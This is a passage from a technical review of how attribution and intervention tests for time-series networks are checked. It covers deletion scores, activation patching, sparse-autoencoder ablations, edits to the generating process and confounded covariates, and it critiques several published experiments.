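The deletion score reversed the order of the two classes with every method for ResNet but hardly distinguished between them for InceptionTime, a difference which the averages don't show. On ramps of different strengths, again with zeros, both scores favored the strong pattern for all three InceptionTime maps. The disagreement therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

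The deletion score may be wrong. ResNet may favour the strong class when it receives an altered series, so deletion would lower its predictions of that class only slightly. A strong wave also contains six cycles, and those left after deletion may still identify it. The clearest evidence comes from changing the replacement value. For ResNet on ramps of different lengths, Integrated Gradients scored 0.116 for short ramps and −0.099 for long ones when noise replaced the deleted values. With zeros, the scores were −0.020 and 0.204. The network, maps and answer key were the same, so the change in replacement value alone reversed the order.

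The region labeled as important may also differ from the region the network uses. Both classes contain the planted pattern, so its presence does not distinguish them. A short pattern differs from a long one in the 30 steps after the short one ends, but the label marks those steps as unimportant. For level shifts, Baer and colleagues suggest that the attribution maps focus on the points where the level changes. If the network uses only those points, a faithful map would miss most of the labeled region.

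Standardization may have created another shortcut. Baer and colleagues standardized the series before training, apparently one at a time. A strong wave increases the standard deviation of the whole series, so dividing by that value shrinks the noise outside the wave. The noise would then have a calculated standard deviation of about 0.75 in the strong class and 0.91 in the weak one. A classifier could use this difference to separate the classes most of the time, and a faithful attribution map would then highlight the supposedly irrelevant background.

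Baer and colleagues conclude that deletion measures the model's sensitivity, which can differ from whether a map highlights the distinguishing pattern. This is a good reason not to substitute a deletion score for localization. They also argue that because both scores differ between classes, attribution methods genuinely perform better for some classes, but this doesn't follow if the answer key describes one class better than the other. The low correlations are hard to interpret because they come from maps of very similar series and don't show whether either score could distinguish a good map from a random one.

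The deletion score and the planted label probably both contribute to the disagreement. The replacement value affects the deletion score, and the label includes steps the network may not need and excludes others that could help it. The experiment cannot show how much each contributes because it does not establish which inputs the trained networks use.

Synthetic data allow a better test because their designers can exactly reverse what they planted. They can halve a strong wave, keep the same noise and standardize the series again, which produces an ordinary member of the weak class instead of an unfamiliar input. If the prediction does not change, the network does not use the planted difference. They can check for the noise shortcut by rescaling only the background. In the forecasting benchmark, removing the decoy while keeping the pulse would show whether the forecaster uses the decoy, and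 so whether an attribution map should highlight it.

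## Interventions inside the network and on the process behind the series

Masking a region replaces part of a real series with made-up or borrowed values. Two other kinds of test avoid this. One changes the intermediate values that the network computes when forecasting. The other changes a setting of the process that generates the series, such as its trend, and produces a complete new series.

### Activation patching

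The intermediate numbers in a network are its activations. Activation patching copies some of them from a run on one series into a run on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classes it as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it takes. In the version for language models that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes, the copying happens in a third run. For a forecaster, the steps are:

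1. Run the forecaster on the original window and store its activations.
2. Run it on a second window that differs in the region of interest, and record the new forecast.
3. Run it on the second window again, but overwrite the activations at one position (for example, one layer's output for one patch of time steps) with those from step 1. The later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much of the change in the forecast this undoes: (patched − second) / (original − second).
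5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other positions.

Suppose the shop's forecast comes from a small network with two hidden units, A = x₂ and B = 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₈, and the output is 0.5A + 0.5B. This simplifies to the earlier formula, 0.7x₂ + 0.3x₈. The second window has sales of 82 on day 2 instead of 102.

| Run | A | B | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original window | 102 | 101.4 | 101.7 |
| Second window | 82 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
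| Second window with A copied from the original | 102 | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| Second window with B copied from the original | 82 | 101.4 | 91.7 |

Copying A restores 10 of the 14 units, and copying B restores the other 4. So about 71% of the effect of day 2 passes through A and 29% through B. An attribution map would give day 2 the same score if the whole effect passed through A, because it identifies the region but not the route from that region to the forecast. Patching shows the route. It can also test whether attention carries a region's information, which is an assumption behind using attention maps for attribution.

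The direction of copying matters when routes can substitute for each other. Suppose instead that both units equal day 2's sales and the network outputs the larger one. Copying either unit's original value into the second run restores the whole forecast, which suggests that each unit fully determines it. But copying either altered value into the original run changes nothing, which suggests that neither unit matters.

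With instance normalization, some information about the input bypasses the network, because the final rescaling uses each window's own mean and standard deviation. If the two windows have different means, restoring every activation in the network still won't restore the forecast. The analyst can choose windows with the same mean and standard deviation, or copy both values along with the activations.

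Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, tested whether attention contributes to PatchTST's forecasts. They used patching, which restores a component's original output in a run on corrupted input. They also set a component's output to zero in every layer of a trained model, and trained a version without attention. The version trained without attention performed within a few percent of the full model, which agrees with what Liang and colleagues found when they replaced PatchTST's attention.

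Kim and Kim's other experiments used linear probes, which predict a property of the series from the activations using a linear formula. On average across eight datasets, the feed-forward layers improved the probes' recovery of properties such as a patch's volatility by 3.2 times as much as attention did. Because information can be present in a network without affecting its output, Kim and Kim claim only that their interventions show which components the forecaster relies on, not that it uses the individual properties they probed.

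### Ablating features of a sparse autoencoder

A single activation often responds to several unrelated patterns, so removing it says little about any one of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. It rewrites the vector of activations x as a sum of a few learned directions,

x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

where b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features. To ablate feature j, the analyst sets zⱼ to zero, computes the sum again, puts the result back into the network and measures the change in the forecast.

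*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) applied this to Chronos-T5-Large, a foundation model with 710 million parameters. Each autoencoder turned 1,024 activations into 8,192 features, with at most 64 active at once. Mishra performed 392 ablations in three encoder layers on the ETT electricity-transformer data. The table shows the rise in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for forecasts that give a range of outcomes. For a single-valued forecast, it equals the absolute error.

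| Encoder layer | Features ablated | Windows | Samples per forecast | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (block 5) | 64 | 256 | 4 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Middle (block 11) | 64 | 256 | 4 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| Last (block 23) | 64 | 256 | 4 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| Last (block 23), larger run | 200 | 1,024 | 8 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested. The larger run gives reason to doubt this. Its 200 effects had a standard deviation of only 0.03, which would be surprising if the features had different functions. When Mishra removed features cumulatively in the same run, the CRPS barely changed, from 3.59 to 3.58.

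The likely explanation is that every ablation also replaces the activations with the autoencoder's approximation of them. If the approximation alone raised the CRPS by about 2.37, all 200 ablations would show that rise even if the forecaster used none of the features. Running the model with the approximation and no ablation would show whether this is the cause, but Mishra does not report such a run. Yıldırım (2026) ran this control on a small PatchTST forecaster in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, and the approximation raised the squared error by 1.7% to 3.3% on electricity data and changed it by less than 0.6% on weather data.

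A constant increase in error of this kind cannot explain the largest effects in the middle layer, where removing one feature raised the CRPS by 38.61, compared with a median increase of 1.26. Some features there evidently matter to the forecast. Yet removing 64 features together brought the CRPS to only 25.32. Mishra seems to have used the same 64 features in both tests, so removing the most important one alone raised the CRPS more than removing all 64.

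In the last layer, cumulatively removing 64 features even improved the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that these features may serve other kinds of data better than ETT. Mishra also notes that the experiments cover one model and one family of datasets, that the smaller runs are statistically limited, and that the feature labels are heuristic. About 83% of the features have no label.

Yıldırım found much weaker effects in the small PatchTST model. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold moved the forecast by about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The results don't contradict each other, because the two models differ enormously in size and amplifying a feature is different from removing it. Yıldırım also cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features even in untrained transformers, so a sensible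 label is not evidence that the network learned the feature.

Neither study connects its features to a highlighted region. To do that, an analyst could change the region and check which features respond, then restore those features to their original strengths and see whether the forecast recovers.

### Activations the network never produces

Changing activations can also create unfamiliar inputs, because the later layers receive the altered activations as their input. Setting a component's output to zero may put it far outside its normal range. Patching copies values that did occur, but it combines them with values from another run. In the shop's network, a real window with sales of 87.7 on day 8 could produce A = 102 and B = 93.4. But in a network with thousands of units and a few hundred inputs, there is usually no window that produces a given mixture of activations.

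Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamical Parameters* that an edit to a network's activations can change the forecast as intended and still be far from any activation change the input causes. They generated pairs of series that had the same noise but differed in one property, such as the slope of a trend. The difference between the two futures shows how the forecast should change. For nine foundation models and seven properties, they then calculated an edit to the activations that would produce this change.

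The edits worked in all 63 combinations and, at the median, changed the forecast by the full expected amount. But when Yang and colleagues changed the series itself, the activations moved in directions almost unrelated to the edits. The median cosine between the edit and this natural change was 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. About 99.6% of the natural change, measured by its squared size, lay in directions that don't affect the forecast to a first approximation.

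An edit to the network's activations that changes the forecast as expected shows that the later layers can produce that change, but the network may never produce it this way on real series. Yang and colleagues note the same limitation in their method. In a patching test, an analyst can reduce this risk by comparing the altered activations with those from many real windows and by repeating the test with several donor windows.

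Another option is to edit features outside the network and turn them back into a series. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the series itself, so it doesn't need the forecaster's activations. The autoencoder breaks a window into learned patterns called concepts, removes some of them and decodes the rest into a new window. The faithfulness score is the squared difference between the model's outputs for the original and new windows. Oublal and colleagues tested the method on classification as well as forecasting. For PatchTST forecasts of the hourly transformer data (ETTh1), TimeSAE scored 2.12 and the next best method scored 1.90.

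The decoder's training favours realistic windows, so its output should be less strange than windows full of zeros. However, the score compares the new window with the original, not with a decoded window that keeps all its concepts. Decoding errors therefore count as effects of the removed concepts, as they probably do in Mishra's ablations. A concept can also cover the whole window, so a large effect need not point to one region.

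### Changing a parameter of the generator

An analyst who simulates a series can change the process that generates it. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) write a series as y = G_θ(t) + ε, where θ contains the generator's parameters and ε is the noise. They change one parameter, hold the other parameters and the noise fixed, and compare the forecasts. Each input is a complete series from a known process, so it has no gaps, flat patches or artificial joins.

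They tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on six processes, with 200 past steps, 200 forecast steps and 50 draws of the noise. They estimated the parameter they had changed from each series and again from its forecast, then checked whether the two estimates agreed.

| Process | Parameter and range | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Average step, −0.05 to 0.05 | Preserved | Too close to zero |
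| Autoregression | Dependence on the last value, −0.5 to 0.98 | Mostly flat forecasts | Mostly flat forecasts |
| Sine wave | Wavelength, 5 to 100 steps | Preserved | Preserved |
| Trend that reverses | Steps between reversals, 5 to 100 | Failed from 50 | Failed from 25 |
| Build-up and release | Release threshold, 5 to 100 | Mostly preserved | Smoothed from 25, lost from 50 |
| Fractional Brownian motion | Persistence of trends, 0.15 to 0.85 | Too smooth | Too smooth |

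Jander and colleagues conclude that both models tend to overestimate persistence. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because a point forecast should be smoother than the series it continues. For example, if each value is independent noise around zero, the best forecast is a flat line at zero. A forecast that drifts very slightly around that line would have a lag-one dependence close to 1, even though it is nearly the best forecast possible.

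Drift raises a similar difficulty. Over 200 steps with a noise standard deviation of 1, the average step has a standard error of about 0.07, larger than any drift in the experiment. TimesFM-2.5 seems to pull its estimate towards zero, which may be reasonable given so little information.

The failures on reversing trends may also be due to the window's length. If the trend reverses every 100 steps, the window contains at most one or two reversals, and Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having so few reversals from the effect of the interval. For the build-up process, the published settings give a rise of about 0.24 per step. Starting from zero, the series would reach only about 48 in 200 steps, too low to cross a threshold of 50 or more. Since the results include peaks near 75 and 100, the experiment probably used other settings, and readers can't tell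 how many releases each window contained.

Comparing the change in the forecast with the change in the true future avoids some of these difficulties. Yang and colleagues do this by subtracting the average from both changes and calculating

gain = Σₕ ΔfₕΔyₕ / Σₕ (Δyₕ)²,

where Δfₕ is the change in the forecast at step h and Δyₕ is the change in the future. Suppose a steeper trend raises the next three values by 1, 2 and 3, and the forecasts rise by 2, 2.5 and 3. After subtracting the averages, the changes are −1, 0, 1 and −0.5, 0, 0.5, so the gain is 0.5. Yang and colleagues then divide by the gain of a reference forecast that knows the type of process, because even a perfect forecaster can't recover everything from a noisy window.

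The median normalized gain was 0.46. For the slope of a linear trend, Chronos-2 scored 0.91, but Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL scored −0.45, −0.69 and −0.82. A steeper rise in the history made these three models' forecasts rise less steeply, although a linear probe could recover the slope from their activations almost perfectly.

### Changing one region through the generator

Experiments that intervene on the process behind a series test a property of the whole series, so they cannot confirm that a highlighted region matters. For example, raising the drift of a random walk by 0.05 raises the first value by 0.05 and the 200th by 10, so the change in the forecast could come from any part of the window.

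A generator can change one region if its designer gives that region its own parameter, such as the height of a planted bump. If the designer also makes the bump affect future values, the correct change in the forecast is known.

In processes with memory, changing one value usually changes the later ones. If each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a new shock, increasing one shock by 10 raises that value by 10 and the next ones by 8, 6.4 and so on. A real disturbance would do the same, but the test then measures the combined effect of changing the region and the values after it. Overwriting only that one value would isolate the region, but the resulting series would require shocks at that step and the next that may be unusually large.

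If the series is a random walk whose steps are independent and share a fixed distribution, the analyst can reorder the steps within the region. From a starting value of 100, steps of +2, −1 and +3 give 102, 101 and 104, while the order −1, +3, +2 gives 99, 102 and 104. The values outside the region stay the same, and the new series is exactly as probable as the original. The order of the steps carries no information about the future, so if the forecast changes, the model depends on the order in a way that the process does not justify.

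Analysts can apply the same idea to real data by adding a known component. Yang and colleagues added trends and sine waves to real windows and compared forecasts for pairs that differed only in the added component. With the strongest added trend, the gain was −0.62 on ETTh1, 0.71 on weather data and 0.89 on electricity data, so a result from one background may not hold on another. Their additions changed whole windows, but an analyst testing an attribution map could add the same short pulse separately to the highlighted stretch and to matched control stretches, then compare the changes in the forecast.

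### When the forecast responds but the outcome does not

At most, these tests can all establish what the forecaster depends on. Suppose the shop sells 20 more units on festival days, and the owner puts up posters on exactly those days. The posters don't affect sales. A forecaster that receives tomorrow's poster plan but no festival calendar should learn to add 20 units whenever the plan includes posters.

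Removing the posters from the input would lower the forecast by 20, so a map that highlights them is faithful. But if the owner puts up posters on an ordinary day, the forecast rises by 20 and sales stay the same. The festival is a confounder, a common cause of the input and the outcome. The posters are useful for forecasting sales as long as the owner keeps to the usual habit.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested whether foundation models make this mistake when users ask what would happen under a different plan. The models accept covariates, which are additional series such as prices or machine settings, along with their planned future values. The main experiment used a simulated control X, an outcome Y and a confounder Z:

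Xₜ = 0.5Xₜ₋₁ + αZₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + βXₜ + γZₜ₋₁ + noise

The immediate effect on Y of raising X by one unit is β. A model that relies on the association between X and Y will also count some of Z's effect as an effect of X. In a simpler version without memory, let β = 0 and α = γ = 1, and let Z and each noise term have a variance of 1. X then has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with Y. Each extra unit of X therefore predicts an increase of 0.5 in Y, although X has no effect on Y.

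Bai ran each model twice on the same 512 past steps, once with a higher version of the future X and once with a lower one, and divided the difference between the forecasts by the difference in X. Z had influenced past X in half of the tests, and in the rest Bai removed that influence by setting α to zero, as a randomized experiment would. A model that estimates the effect of X should produce the same estimate in both halves, so Bai calls the difference between the two estimates the confounding gap. A model can also have no gap because it doesn't use X, as with TimesFM-2.5 without its covariate layer.

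The next table shows the models' estimates of X's effect when the true effect was zero. It also shows how much of the gap remained in the main tests, where β was 1, after the models received the future values of Z. With those values, ordinary least squares removes the confounding completely.

| Model | False effect, future Z not given | False effect, future Z given | Share of gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
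| Chronos-2 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 58% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 107% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.44 | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 with covariate layer | 0.72 | 0.31 | 88% |
| Least squares | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0% |

With randomized histories, the same models reported false effects within about 0.01 of zero, so the errors come from the confounding.

When Z is hidden, a false effect is unavoidable because X's effect cannot be distinguished from Z's in the data. To separate this problem from model failure, Bai built pairs of processes in which X and Y were related in the same way but X had different effects. Given Z, including its future values, least squares recovered the whole difference between the effects. Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 34%, although both had the information they needed.

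Bai set the thresholds for classifying the results before running any foundation model, and reports three later amendments. The first changed the main measure to the response at the first forecast step, because a least-squares check did not match the theory under the original measure. The second added a label for responses more confounded than the plan had allowed for, though Bai still reports their original verdict of "unclassified". The third corrected an error that had hidden much of how Bai's attempted repairs worsened the forecasts.

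The audit also used two physical systems whose controls follow random walks, so the true effects can be estimated from the pooled data. In a wind tunnel, X was the load on the intake fan, Z the load on the exhaust fan and Y the air pressure. In a light tunnel, X and Z were the currents to red and green lights and Y was the reading from a colour sensor. Over short windows, two random walks often move together by chance, which produces temporary confounding.

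Here the models instead underestimated the effect. In the wind tunnel, Chronos-2 predicted 33% to 47% of the true effect and TiRex-2 predicted 18% to 22%, depending on what information they received about Z. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2 predicted 56% to 84%. Their responses hardly varied with the confounding in the window. A forecaster's response to an input can therefore be larger or smaller than the real effect.

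Bai reduced the problem by training Chronos-2 further on 3,000 simulated series with randomized controls. The preregistered target was to at least halve the gap while raising the forecasting error by no more than 5%. One version that met this target cut the gap by 52% to 61% and raised the error by 1% to 3%. But when X had no effect and the future of Z was unknown, this version still produced a false effect of 0.41, down from 0.47.

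It may be impossible to check the estimated effect using observational data alone. Bai tried the procedure on ETTh1, with an electrical transformer's oil temperature as the outcome and one of its loads as the control. Least squares gave an effect of −0.25 and Chronos-2 gave +0.08. The degree of confounding barely varied between windows, so the data could not show whether either estimate was right. Bai concludes that only an experiment on the transformer or an audit on simulated data could help.

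Although the audit changed planned future values and most attribution maps highlight the past, the same reasoning applies to a highlighted stretch of a past covariate, since a confounder could have produced both that stretch and the outcome. Testing the forecaster more thoroughly cannot show that the stretch affected the outcome. To claim that, an analyst needs to use data in which someone set the covariate at random, or to measure and adjust for every common cause.
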